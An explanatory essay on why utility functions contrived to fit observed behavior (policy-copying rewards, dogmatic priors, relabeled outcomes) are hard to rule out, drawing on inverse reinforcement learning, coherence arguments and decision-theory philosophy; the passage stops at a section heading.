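# Ruling out gerrymandered utility functions when inferring goals from behavior

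## What is a gerrymandered utility function?

A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes that an agent prefers. An agent is anything that chooses, such as a person, an animal, a company or a machine. Economists and computer scientists often observe an agent's behavior and infer the utility function that would make its choices the best ones available. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives typical examples: a labor economist watches workers choose between job offers, a health economist studies physicians' treatment decisions to find the trade-off between risk and benefit, and an engineer records expert drivers to find out what they are aiming at.

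Many utility functions fit the same behavior, and some of them are absurd. A gerrymandered, or contrived, utility function fits the behavior only because the values it assigns change with facts that have no bearing on what the agent wants, such as the date or the agent's own past actions. The word comes from American politics, where a gerrymandered district has a winding border drawn to include the right voters. Similarly, an observer can contrive a preference to match exactly the choices the agent happened to make. Most people would immediately dismiss such a utility function, but it is much harder to justify dismissing it.

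### The basic terms

Most formal work on the subject models choice as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has four parts. A state is the situation in which the agent chooses, such as being at a junction in a car at ten past eight with half a tank of gas. An action is something the agent can do there, such as turning left. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after each action, for example the chance that turning left leads into a traffic jam. The reward function gives a number to each state, or to each pair of a state and an action. The driver might lose one point for every minute on the road. For some tasks everyone knows the reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of chess, where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1.

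"Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. Where the past does matter, the modeler can include it in the state, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) mention in a footnote to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. This also lets a reward function depend on anything the agent has ever done.

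A history is the full sequence of states and actions, such as the whole drive from door to door. Its utility is the sum of the rewards along the way, with later rewards usually counting for less:

U = r(s₀, a₀) + β r(s₁, a₁) + β² r(s₂, a₂) + …

Here r is the reward function, s and a are the state and action at each step, and β is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With β = 0.9, a point tomorrow is worth nine tenths of a point today. A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state or after each history, such as taking the ring road on weekdays and driving through the center on Sundays. An optimal policy achieves the highest expected utility.

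Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behavior, the reverse of planning, which derives a policy from a reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced IRL in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, where they identified its central difficulty, which they called "degeneracy". A large set of reward functions makes the same observed policy optimal. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because adding a constant to a reward function or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change the agent's preferences. The ambiguity from gerrymandered functions matters because they attribute different preferences to the agent.

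### Ann's eight mornings

Ann has one hot drink every morning. From the 1st to the 8th of the month, she drinks coffee on the 3rd and the 7th and tea on the other six days. Her sleep diary shows two bad nights, just before the two coffee mornings.

Perhaps Ann prefers tea and sometimes slips, reaching for the wrong jar before she is properly awake. To turn this into a forecast one needs a model of slips. The usual one makes the agent Boltzmann-rational, which means that she chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so that costlier mistakes are rarer. With two drinks,

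P(tea) = e^u(tea) / (e^u(tea) + e^u(coffee)).

Three teas for every coffee then correspond to a gap of ln 3, or about 1.1, between the two values. This gap fits her record best, but it still gives this exact sequence of drinks a probability of only (3/4)⁶ × (1/4)², about 1.1 percent.

Or perhaps Ann prefers tea unless she slept badly, in which case she prefers coffee. Under this explanation, all eight choices are what she wanted, and the sequence has a probability of 1. The sequence also has a probability of 1 if she prefers tea except on the 3rd and the 7th, or if she wants to do whatever she does. This last explanation assigns a utility of 1 to the drink she in fact takes and 0 to the other, so it would have fitted any other eight mornings equally well.

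The 9th morning separates them, though only if the night before goes badly.

| Explanation | Probability of the eight mornings | 9th morning after a good night | 9th morning after a bad night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea, with slips | about 1.1% | tea, with probability 3/4 | tea, with probability 3/4 |
| Tea unless she slept badly | 100% | tea | coffee |
| Tea except on the 3rd and 7th | 100% | tea | tea |
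| Whatever she does | 100% | no prediction | no prediction |

The last row is empty because nobody can work out what this utility function rewards on the 9th without already knowing what Ann will drink. The calendar explanation forecasts tea, but that forecast comes from our habit of expecting exceptions to stop, not from the evidence. "Tea except on the 3rd and 7th, and coffee from the 9th onwards" also fits the same eight mornings perfectly. There are 2⁷ = 128 ways to assign a favorite drink to each of the seven mornings after the 8th, and the record is compatible with all of them.

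### Bad nights and dates

The sleep explanation and the calendar explanation have the same form, since both make Ann's favorite drink depend on some further fact. Yet people give explanations like the first in everyday conversation and would not take the second seriously.

Ordinary preferences often depend on circumstances, so such dependence alone cannot make a utility function gerrymandered. People want umbrellas when it rains, for example. Economists call this state-dependent utility and need it to analyze insurance, where the value of a sum of money to someone may depend on whether they are still healthy. Banning all such dependence would rule out the sleep explanation as well as the calendar one.

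Banning dates is not enough either. If Ann's father always drank coffee and she drinks it on his birthday in his memory, her preference depends on the calendar but is not contrived. Philosophers know this difficulty from Nelson Goodman, who defined the predicate "grue" in the late 1940s. A thing is grue if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, but "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" imply different colors for emeralds first examined later. The blog post *Proving grue's temporality* (2008) gives the obvious reply that "grue" is a "gerrymandered predicate" because it refers to a particular time. It then gives the standard objection that people who grew up with "grue" and its partner "bleen" would have to mention a time to define "green".

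The objection also applies to Ann. Let "teffee" be tea on every date except the 3rd and 7th, and coffee on those two; let "coftea" be the reverse. Ann has drunk teffee every morning, so to a native speaker of this language her tastes are constant. That speaker would need dates to define "tea", which is teffee on most days and coftea on the 3rd and 7th. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility* adds that dependence on time does not disqualify a concept. Cosmologists can use "within 30 milliseconds of the big bang" in good hypotheses, even though it refers to a particular time.

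Economists who study choice make a distinction that comes closer to fitting Ann's case. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, define a frame as observable information that affects a choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. The order of names on a ballot and an online shop's default option are both frames. They contrast this with a matchmaker, who rightly picks different men for different women because each pairing is a different outcome. On this view, the date on Ann's calendar could at most be a frame, while a bad night may change what a cup of coffee does for her.

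The definition depends heavily on the word "irrelevant", though, and Salant and Rubinstein assume irrelevance rather than derive it from choices. They restrict their model to information that works only through "procedural or psychological factors". Dalton and Ghosal (2010) present this definition alongside a parallel one by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, whose "ancillary condition" is a feature of the environment that may affect behavior but "is not taken as relevant". I think that wording makes it clearer that someone has to judge what is relevant.

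Even the sleep explanation is uncertain, because a bad night could lead Ann to choose coffee for different reasons. She may need the caffeine, which would make coffee the better drink for her that morning. Or she may be so bleary that she grabs the nearest jar even though she wants tea, in which case the bad night is a frame. Both explanations fit the eight mornings and predict coffee after the next bad night. They differ over why sleep affects her choice, which a list of drinks and nights doesn't show.

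A circumstance is relevant when it changes what the agent gets, as she sees it, from one of the options. A utility function's dependence on a circumstance is contrived when the circumstance makes no such difference and is included only to make the function fit her behavior. Philosophers have tried to turn this distinction into a test that does not simply appeal to our sense of what is silly, but the distinction is clear enough to use without one.

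### Why the explanation matters

People infer preferences to predict what will happen when something changes. Any of the perfect fits would summarize what Ann drank, but a plain list would do that better. If Ann buys a better mattress, the sleep explanation predicts that she will more or less stop drinking coffee, while the calendar explanation predicts no change.

Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied so little that past behavior alone could not show what a cut would do, so Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences from how they bought, kept and traded cars, then computed how they would act under other tax rates. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on gas could leave most citizens better off, bring in more revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions.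 A utility function that merely encoded who bought which car under the old tax could not have predicted these effects. More generally, Rawat and Rust point out that an analyst can always take the logarithm of the probability of each action and call it the reward. This reward fits the observed behavior perfectly but can still give wrong predictions in a new environment, because the consequences that actions had in the old one are built into it.

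The hoped-for benefits of IRL depend on avoiding gerrymandered utility functions. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell's view of the reward function as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Armstrong and Mindermann likewise say that inferring a reward is often better than imitating a policy when a machine has to outperform the person, work somewhere new or be open to inspection. A reward for doing whatever Ann does offers none of these advantages, because it only restates her policy.

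The explanations also have different implications for how to help Ann. Suppose a friend is making her drink on the 9th, after a bad night. If she prefers tea and sometimes slips, the friend should make tea, and might move the coffee to a higher shelf. If bad sleep makes her want coffee, the friend should make coffee and leave it on its usual shelf. If the calendar explanation is right, the friend should make tea. If Ann wants to do whatever she does, nothing the friend does can help or harm her. Even if the friend hides the tea and she drinks coffee, her utility is as high as it can be, because drinking coffee is then what she does.

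A helper also needs more than a utility function that accurately predicts a person's choices. In *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, Rubinstein and Salant (2008) distinguish behavioral preferences, which describe a person's choices, from mental preferences, which reflect the person's well-being. In one of their examples, someone receives the files of two candidates, A and B, in alphabetical order and chooses A. An observer concludes that this person thinks more highly of A, but the person ignored the contents and took the top file. In another example, a person has clear, measurable desires but, because of some fault or bad rule of thumb, always picks the option that satisfies those desires least. These choices are consistent, so a utility function can predict all of them, but it ranks the options in the reverse order of what the person wants, and a helper who trusted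 it would do harm each time.

Without Ann's sleep diary, her friend also couldn't tell whether she had a reason for the odd coffee or chose it at random. Economists who model sequences of choices usually attribute such a choice to circumstances that Ann knew about and the observer did not. A common form of IRL attributes it to randomness in how she chooses. Kang proves that under matching assumptions the two models assign the same probabilities to everything in the record, so no amount of such data could distinguish them. The coffee on the 3rd was the right drink for Ann that morning according to the economists' model, but may have been a random choice according to the IRL model.

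### Priors and complexity

The slip explanation fits the evidence about ninety times worse than each of the other three, including the two silly ones, so anyone who still takes it seriously must be relying on something besides fit. In probability theory, this is usually the prior, the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence comes in. A doctor who hears a cough in January thinks of a cold before tuberculosis, although both would explain the cough. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a hypothesis after the evidence is proportional to its prior multiplied by the probability it gave to the evidence. An observer who initially thought slips a thousand times more likely than a calendar-driven taste would still think them about eleven times more likely after Ann's eight mornings.

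*Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (2015) treats utility functions as hypotheses that explain the behavior of a physical structure, and gives a lower prior probability to those that take more symbols to write in some programming language. The standard measure of this length is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs an object. A list of a million teas has low complexity because a short program can print "tea" a million times. If each drink is instead picked by coin toss, there is almost certainly no description much shorter than the list itself.

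A simplicity prior gives a hypothesis of complexity K a weight proportional to 2^−K, so each additional bit halves the weight. A factor of ninety equals about six and a half bits. The slip explanation would therefore become more probable than the calendar explanation if its program, including the rate of slips, were at least seven bits shorter.

The count depends on the programming language. A hypothesis's complexity differs between any two languages by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that this constant can be arbitrarily large. One can always design a language that gives a favorite hypothesis the code "0" and all its rivals very long codes. In a language with a built-in word for teffee, the calendar explanation would be about as short as "Ann likes tea" is in ours.

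## Why does some utility function fit any behavior?

The explanation that Ann wants to do whatever she does would work for any agent, and the proof is short. The AI researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, starts from an agent's complete policy, π, and defines a utility for taking action a after history h:

U(h, a) = 1 if π takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

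The policy-copying reward is 1 at each step where the agent acts as π would, and 0 otherwise. Following π therefore gives the maximum reward at every step. A policy that departs from π at step t loses βᵗ, where β is the discount factor, and can't make up the loss later because no step's reward exceeds 1. So π is optimal, and any policy that ever acts differently does worse.

The proof uses no facts about the world. Transition probabilities normally determine whether an action is a good idea, but here they don't matter, because each action brings its reward immediately, whatever it leads to.

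### A twitching robot

The standard example in this debate is a machine that lies on the floor and twitches. Suppose it can twitch left, twitch right or keep still, and it follows a stored list that begins left, right, right, still. Without discounting, the first four steps go as follows.

| Policy | Actions | Utility at each step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's own list | left, right, right, still | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 |
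| The list with one slip | left, right, left, still | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 3 |
| Never moving | still, still, still, still | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 |

If the room catches fire at the third step, the utility function still assigns 1 to twitching right and 0 to twitching left, even if twitching left would have rolled the robot out of danger.

The construction needs a small change when the agent can affect how long it keeps acting. If the robot's third twitch hits its off switch, for example, following the list yields a total of only 3. A robot that kept still for that step and then returned to the list would miss one point but gain one at every later step for as long as it ran. Assigning a utility of 0 to following π and −1 to departing from it solves this, because the robot's own total is then 0 however long it runs, and no total can be higher.

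If a robot twitches at random, the utility function has to give 1 to every twitch the robot might make. Expected utility is an average, so randomizing between two actions can be optimal only if they are equally good. This function makes the random policy optimal, but it also makes always twitching left optimal, if left is one of the possible twitches.

### Rewards that never vary

Any constant reward, including zero, also fits the robot's behavior. If every state gives reward c, every policy has the same total discounted reward, c + βc + β²c + … = c/(1 − β), so twitching is as good as any other policy.

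Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly which rewards make a given policy optimal. Label the actions so that the observed policy takes action 1 in every state. The policy is optimal if, for every other action a,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − βP₁)⁻¹ r ≥ 0.

Here r lists the reward of each state, P₁ and Pₐ are the tables of transition probabilities under the two actions, and I is the identity matrix. The factor (I − βP₁)⁻¹ turns the rewards into the long-run value of each state under the policy. Multiplying by P₁ − Pₐ compares the average value of the next state under the two actions. When the reward is constant, every state has the same value, and since the probabilities in each row sum to 1, the difference is 0, which only just satisfies the condition.

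Ng and Russell responded by treating IRL as an optimization problem, as The Gradient explains. Among the rewards that fit, they look for one under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin. This eliminates the constant reward, whose margin is zero. But it would not eliminate policy-copying rewards if rewards could depend on the whole history. For example, a reward could give 1 per step until the first departure from π and 0 forever after. A single departure would lose the agent all the reward it could still have received, which is the largest margin possible for rewards between 0 and 1. Ng and Russell avoid this problem because their rewards depend only on the state.

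### Contrived beliefs

Shah's function fits the behavior because it gives the agent contrived goals. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, has pointed out that one can contrive the agent's beliefs instead. Suppose Ann has an ordinary goal, staying alive, but is convinced that coffee would kill her on any day except the 3rd and the 7th, and that tea would kill her on those two days. Given those beliefs, her eight drinks were the only sensible choices.

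Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), contains a formal version for AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, weights them by a prior that favors simple ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Leike constructs a "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI follow any given computable policy as long as the policy's expected future rewards do not fall too close to zero.

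A made-up example shows why the rewards matter. Suppose the robot wants a charged battery, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step and β = 0.9, so its total discounted reward is at most 10. Twitching earns it 0.1 per step, or 1 in total. The robot gives probability p to the hypothesis that any departure from its list will drain the battery for good, and 1 − p to the world being normal. Departing is then worth at most 10(1 − p), so if p is above 0.9 the robot keeps twitching. If twitching earned only 0.01 per step, p would have to be above 0.99. Experience can't correct the robot's belief, because both hypotheses predict the same observations while it follows its list, and it never stops following it.

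An agent's beliefs can also make every policy optimal, as a constant reward does. Under what Leike calls the "indifference prior", an agent that cares only about a fixed number of steps expects the same reward whatever it does in those steps.

Requiring Pareto optimality, which is weaker than optimality, does not exclude foolish policies. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Marcus Hutter prove that every policy meets this condition once the class of environments is broad enough. For any policy π and any rival to it, the class contains an environment in which the rival does worse. Their proof uses environments with only finitely many states, so the problem does not depend on exotic environments.

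Restricting the utility function alone is therefore not enough. An observer who accepts only sensible goals, such as staying alive or keeping a battery charged, can still explain any behavior by adjusting the agent's assumed beliefs. Kosoy's remedy penalizes complicated beliefs as well as complicated goals.

### Why the constructed function predicts nothing new

You can write down Shah's function from the policy, and recover the policy from the function by looking up which action scores 1 after each history. The two contain the same information, so the function can't predict anything that the policy doesn't already specify.

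An observer who has seen only part of the policy is worse off. Many policy-copying rewards fit the record, and the observer can't tell which of them to keep until the next action, as on Ann's 9th morning.

An ordinary goal does allow predictions about new situations, as the sleep explanation did about Ann's new mattress. Shah gives an example with tic-tac-toe in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*. One player finds its moves by searching ahead, while another reads its moves from a table. If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the searching player is still optimal, but the table player loses to any sensible opponent. An observer who thought the searching player was trying to win could have predicted its moves in the reversed game without having seen it play that game. The explanation that it was trying to follow a particular policy would not have helped, unless the observer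 already knew what that policy did under the new rules.

### The dispute over coherence arguments

Coherence arguments start from the idea that an agent with inconsistent preferences will harm itself by its own standards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gives several in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). In one, someone prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. This person is about to receive a mushroom slice and pays a penny to have pineapple instead, then accepts free swaps to onions and back to mushrooms. The person ends up with the original slice and one penny less. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, because keeping the slice and the penny would have been strictly better.

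Similar arguments apply to choices under uncertainty. Many people prefer a guaranteed $1 million to a 90 percent chance of $5 million, yet also prefer a 45 percent chance of $5 million to a 50 percent chance of $1 million. Tossing a coin first, and playing only if it lands tails, turns the 100 and 90 percent chances into 50 and 45 percent chances. So before the toss, someone with these preferences would pay a penny to switch from the $1 million option to the $5 million one. If the coin then landed tails, they would pay another penny to switch back.

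Yudkowsky concludes from a family of such results that an agent which avoids dominated strategies will look as if it is maximizing expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. He argues that strong enough optimization in an AI should remove any incoherence humans could easily predict, so a very capable AI should look coherent to us.

Shah replies that any behavior can look like utility maximization. The usual mathematical basis for describing agents as utility maximizers is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It shows that an agent whose preferences between gambles satisfy certain axioms acts as though it maximized the expected value of some utility function over outcomes. But in a deterministic world, most of the axioms have nothing to apply to. The remaining requirement is that preferences between outcomes be transitive,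 so an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. An observer who counts whole histories as outcomes can always satisfy this requirement by ranking the history that happened above the others. Perhaps the pizza customer wanted exactly that evening, including the penny, though philosophers disagree about when one may redescribe outcomes like this.

Behavior that fits a utility function under one definition of "outcome" can look incoherent under a narrower one. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, discusses this in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). A traveler might pay $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are complete histories of the world, the traveler may like round trips. If outcomes are snapshots of the world at a single moment, the traveler looks incoherent for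 spending $150 to end up in the same place.

Allowing only goals about snapshots rules out too much, however. Ngo imagines an author who wants at least one person to read a certain book every year for the next thousand years. There may be no snapshot with enough information to tell whether this happened, because records can be lost or false. Someone who wants to play a great song all the way through has the same kind of goal. They would not be satisfied with playing only the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest.

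Snapshots also rule out too little behavior. The traveler comes back older, with new memories and perhaps a sunburn, so an observer can treat San Francisco before the trip and San Francisco after it as different outcomes, and the incoherence disappears. We ignore such details when we judge people, but no coherence theorem requires an agent to ignore them. Ngo has since lost confidence in these two definitions of coherence, though not in the broad argument. That argument seems right on its main point, which is that an observer has to decide beforehand that sunburn and memories don't matter in order to call the traveler incoherent.

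Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, accepts that any behavior could be coherent. But in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), she argues that coherence still tells us something about what to expect, because a consideration can make some behavior less likely without making it impossible. She also argues that coherence depends on an agent's internal preferences rather than those an observer might attribute to it.

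In one of her examples, an assistant program agrees to a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 and can't go to the morning classes. An observer could suppose that it wanted this exact sequence of deals. But if it actually wants its user to have a good membership and more money, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change. Grace expects such changes to make agents less conflicted without making their goals stranger. A creature that inconsistently trades a red ball for anything from ten to fifteen blue ones will probably settle on about twelve, and is unlikely to start wanting one particular sequence of trades. It will usually pursue its goals more effectively after the change because it wastes less.

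It is unclear how strong this pressure is. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists conditions that must hold for the pressure to change an agent from within. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, stand to lose enough from it to make fixing it a priority, want to avoid that loss, and be able to change its own preferences. Humans have had hundreds of thousands of years to become consistent, as Grace observes, and still make the inconsistent choices about the $1 million and the $5 million.

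Grace's argument gives someone inferring goals from behavior a reason to think contrived preferences are rare, and so to assign them a low prior. But they can't use it to identify such preferences when they occur. Grace grants that a creature that really values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days is under no internal pressure to change, because its preferences don't conflict.

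The philosopher Elliott Thornley separately questions whether the theorems support Yudkowsky's conclusion at all. Expected utility theory assumes that preferences are complete, meaning that an agent either prefers one of two options or is exactly indifferent between them. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. That person isn't indifferent, since a dollar would break an exact tie, and no utility function represents such preferences. Yet Thornley argues that the person can avoid dominated strategies by never choosing anything worse than an option they already turned down. His argument is compatible with Shah's result, because an observer who sees only the choices can still construct a utility function that fits them.

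Yudkowsky's examples all depend on a prior view of what matters. He stipulates that a hospital administrator "only cares about maximizing the total number of lives saved", and he counts the mushroom slice at the end of the pizza story as the same outcome as the one at the start. He also says that coherence does not determine which things to value. The axioms of expected utility apply only after someone has decided which outcomes count as different. If outcomes can differ in any fact, all behavior satisfies the axioms, so the grounds for rejecting a gerrymandered utility function have to come from outside them.

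## Can philosophy say which facts a preference may depend on?

The axioms of expected utility leave open which outcomes count as different. The philosopher John Broome thinks this gap undermines the popular view that rationality requires only consistency. He argued in *Weighing Goods* (1991) and *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) that consistency requirements forbid nothing unless there are also rational limits on what people may care about. If he is right, anyone who calls a set of choices inconsistent has already judged some preferences unreasonable.

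Broome criticizes a view that goes back to David Hume, who wrote in 1740 that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. Moderate Humeans hold that no preference is irrational by itself, but that preferences can be irrational together if they conflict. Extreme Humeans accept any pattern of preferences. Broome argues that the moderate position collapses into the extreme one, which few people find attractive.

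### Maurice's holidays

Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, reconstructs the argument from Broome's example of Maurice. Maurice chooses staying home over visiting Rome, visiting Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over staying home. His preferences form a cycle, like those of the pizza customer.

Maurice has an explanation. He would look like a coward if he turned down a mountaineering trip to stay home, but nobody thinks it cowardly to turn down Rome. For him, then, staying home is really two outcomes: staying home after turning down Rome (H_R) and staying home after turning down mountaineering (H_M). From best to worst, his ranking is

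H_R > Rome > mountaineering > H_M.

This ranking has no cycle, and all three of his choices agree with it.

Maurice's explanation sounds reasonable, but anyone can use the same trick, and Broome asks where it will end. If we label every outcome with the alternative the person turned down, the three pairs formed by three options give six labeled outcomes, each belonging to only one pair. Transitivity applies only when two preferences share an outcome, as when someone prefers A to B and B to C. After the relabeling, no two preferences share an outcome, so they can't violate transitivity. Someone whose preferences form a cycle out of carelessness passes the test as easily as Maurice does.

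Even if a rational person should also be able to rank H_R against H_M, nobody ever has to choose between them, because turning down Rome and turning down mountaineering happen on different occasions. Broome concludes that if any relabeling is acceptable, rationality places no limits on what he calls practical preferences, the ones that can guide an actual choice.

Broome considers two remedies. The first is a principle he calls individuation by justifiers, which treats two outcomes as the same unless they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. The second is a requirement of indifference, which lets people distinguish outcomes as finely as they like but requires them to be indifferent between any two whose differences don't justify a preference.

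A traveler could make the same three choices as Maurice without caring about looking cowardly. Suppose she distinguishes the two ways of staying home only because "mountaineering" is a longer word than "Rome". Under the principle of individuation, staying home is a single outcome, so her preferences form a cycle. Under the requirement of indifference, she must value H_R and H_M equally, but she ranks H_R at the top and H_M at the bottom. She is irrational either way. Maurice avoids the same charge only if not wanting to look cowardly is a good enough reason to care about what he turned down.

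A Humean can't accept either remedy, because both rule out some preferences based on their content. Broome concludes that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

Broome's remedies would give an observer of Ann the right results. Tea on the 3rd and tea on the 5th differ in date, and a date alone doesn't justify a preference, so the calendar explanation would make her irrational. A preference for coffee on her father's birthday, in his memory, would be justified. But an observer must already know which differences justify a preference to apply the remedies, and Mamou notes that critics of Humeanism disagree about which preferences to prohibit.

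A second difficulty is that Broome's remedies concern what Ann may rationally want, while the observer is trying to find out what she actually wants, and people sometimes want irrational things. To infer one from the other, the observer must also assume that people's preferences are mostly reasonable.

### Humean replies

Humeans have tried to allow Maurice's explanation without allowing every explanation. An example from the economist Amartya Sen shows why forbidding them all would be a mistake. A guest takes one of two pieces of fruit and leaves the other for the host. The guest chooses a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but politely chooses the small apple over the big one. These choices form a cycle only if the description of the outcomes omits politeness.

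The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people want the properties of an outcome rather than the outcome itself. An evening at the movies can appeal to John because it would be entertaining and put him off because it would disappoint his mother. Pettit thinks decision theory has to rely on everyday psychology to tell which properties count.

The philosopher James Dreier would ask Maurice whether he cares about what he turned down. If Maurice hadn't noticed the cycle, or didn't mind it, his preferences would be irrational. If he does care, he should have other preferences that show it, including some that no real choice could reveal. In particular, he should rank staying home after turning down Rome above going mountaineering. This ranking would show that he climbs to avoid looking like a coward, not because he likes climbing.

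Mamou replies with the case of Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to staying home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she chooses home over Rome because going to Rome when she could have stayed home makes her homesick. For her, Rome counts as two options, depending on what she turned down, and she would rather go mountaineering than stay home whatever she had turned down. She fails Dreier's test, although her reasons seem as good as Maurice's. Dreier could extend the test to all such imaginary comparisons, but Mamou considers it implausible that people should have to work through them before anyone accepts how they describe their options.

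Mamou's own defense of moderate Humeanism starts from how decision theorists set up a problem. Leonard Savage, who gave the theory one of its standard forms in 1954, required a description of the possible states of the world to leave out nothing relevant. A textbook problem about betting on the color of a ball may list only the money at stake, on the assumption that the bettor gets no pleasure from the color itself. Mamou's "relevance claim" is that the description already includes everything the agent cares about.

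Maurice therefore can't defend two descriptions at once. His preferences are cyclical and irrational if Rome, mountaineering and home are all that matter to him, but consistent if it also matters what he turned down. Decision theory can test his preferences only after someone has settled on a description. On this view, Broome's argument concerns an earlier stage, which needs a separate theory of how to represent a decision. Mamou admits that an argument against Humeanism might still succeed at that stage.

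This reply may satisfy Maurice, who knows what he cares about, but it doesn't help an observer who doesn't know this. The observer has to infer from three choices both which outcomes Maurice distinguishes and how he ranks them. Any set of choices is consistent under some description, so requiring the correct description doesn't let the observer rule out any choices as inconsistent. Mamou warns that if we don't assume the description is right, we could "systematically blame the representation and save the agent's reasoning".

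An experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman illustrates the difficulty. They told people that a disease was expected to kill 600 people and asked them to choose between programs to fight it. Most preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-third chance of saving all 600. But when the options were 400 people dying for certain or a one-third chance that nobody would die, most preferred the gamble. The numbers are the same in both versions, so researchers usually call these choices inconsistent. Mamou points out that this assumes people care only about how many live and die. Someone who cared whether a program "saves" people or merely lets them not die could make both choices consistently. Caring about the wording seems absurd when hundreds of lives are at stake, but that is a judgment about what is worth caring about, and Broome says we need such judgments.

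Changing the mathematics doesn't remove the need for such judgments. Richard Jeffrey developed a version of decision theory in which the value of a broad outcome is the average value of its more specific versions, weighted by their probabilities. For Maurice,

V(home) = P(coward | home) × V(home and coward) + P(not coward | home) × V(home and not coward),

where "coward" means that he looks like one. One might hope that this link between broad and specific outcomes would stop people from explaining away a cycle. But suppose Maurice values staying home at 10 if he doesn't look like a coward and at 0 if he does, Rome at 7 and mountaineering at 4. When the alternative is Rome, he is certain not to look like a coward, so home is worth 10 and he stays there. When the alternative is mountaineering, he is certain to look like one, so home is worth 0 and he goes climbing. His values explain all three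 choices, and Jeffrey's formula would work just as well for the traveler who cares about the length of words.

### Future-Tuesday Indifference

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described a man whose preferences depend on an apparently irrelevant fact, the day of the week. The man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the usual way, except those on Tuesdays. He minds pain on a Tuesday as much as anyone while it is happening, but doesn't care about it beforehand. He would choose an agonizing operation next Tuesday over a slight pain next Wednesday, even though he knows how much the operation will hurt. Parfit thought this preference was plainly irrational, whereas a Humean can call it strange but can't criticize it for what it is about.

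Sharon Street, a philosopher who thinks that what a person has reason to do depends on what that person already values, has defended the man. The blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) summarizes her argument and replies to it. Street distinguishes two ways to imagine the case. In one, the man's preferences change at midnight, so on Monday he arranges to suffer the next day, and on Tuesday he tries to get out of it. It is almost as though a different person took over his body each Tuesday, so we may object to the plan because it seems cruel to someone else.

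Alternatively, his attitude to Tuesday's pain might stay the same all week, so that he doesn't mind it even while he feels it. Street calls this man Indy. Every Tuesday he becomes detached from pain, much as a Buddhist monk might while walking on hot coals. If he doesn't really suffer on Tuesdays, it is reasonable for him to schedule painful operations then.

The reply is that Indy doesn't care about Tuesdays as such. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday by noticing that pain had stopped bothering him. Like most people, he prefers to feel pain when it will make him suffer least. The case that needs defending is a man whose pain feels the same every day and who discounts Tuesday's pain only because the day is called Tuesday.

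The post proposes a choice that would tell the two apart. Indy can experience intense suffering on Tuesday, caused by a machine that first convinces him it is Wednesday so that he can't detach himself, or he can wait until Wednesday and experience moderate suffering. If he chooses Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays, and if he chooses Tuesday, he no longer seems reasonable.

This test separates the date from what usually happens to Indy on that date, so it could reveal whether someone's preference is really about Tuesdays. It can't show that such a preference is irrational. The post relies on intuition for that, as it acknowledges. An observer who ruled out Tuesday preferences altogether would also be wrong about someone who had one, because that person would keep choosing the Tuesday operation.

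The problem with the preference may be that it makes an arbitrary exception. We prefer scientific theories without arbitrary exceptions, and we could apply the same standard to people's goals. But as the teffee example showed, an exception in one vocabulary can look like a constant taste in another.

### From grue to Karl

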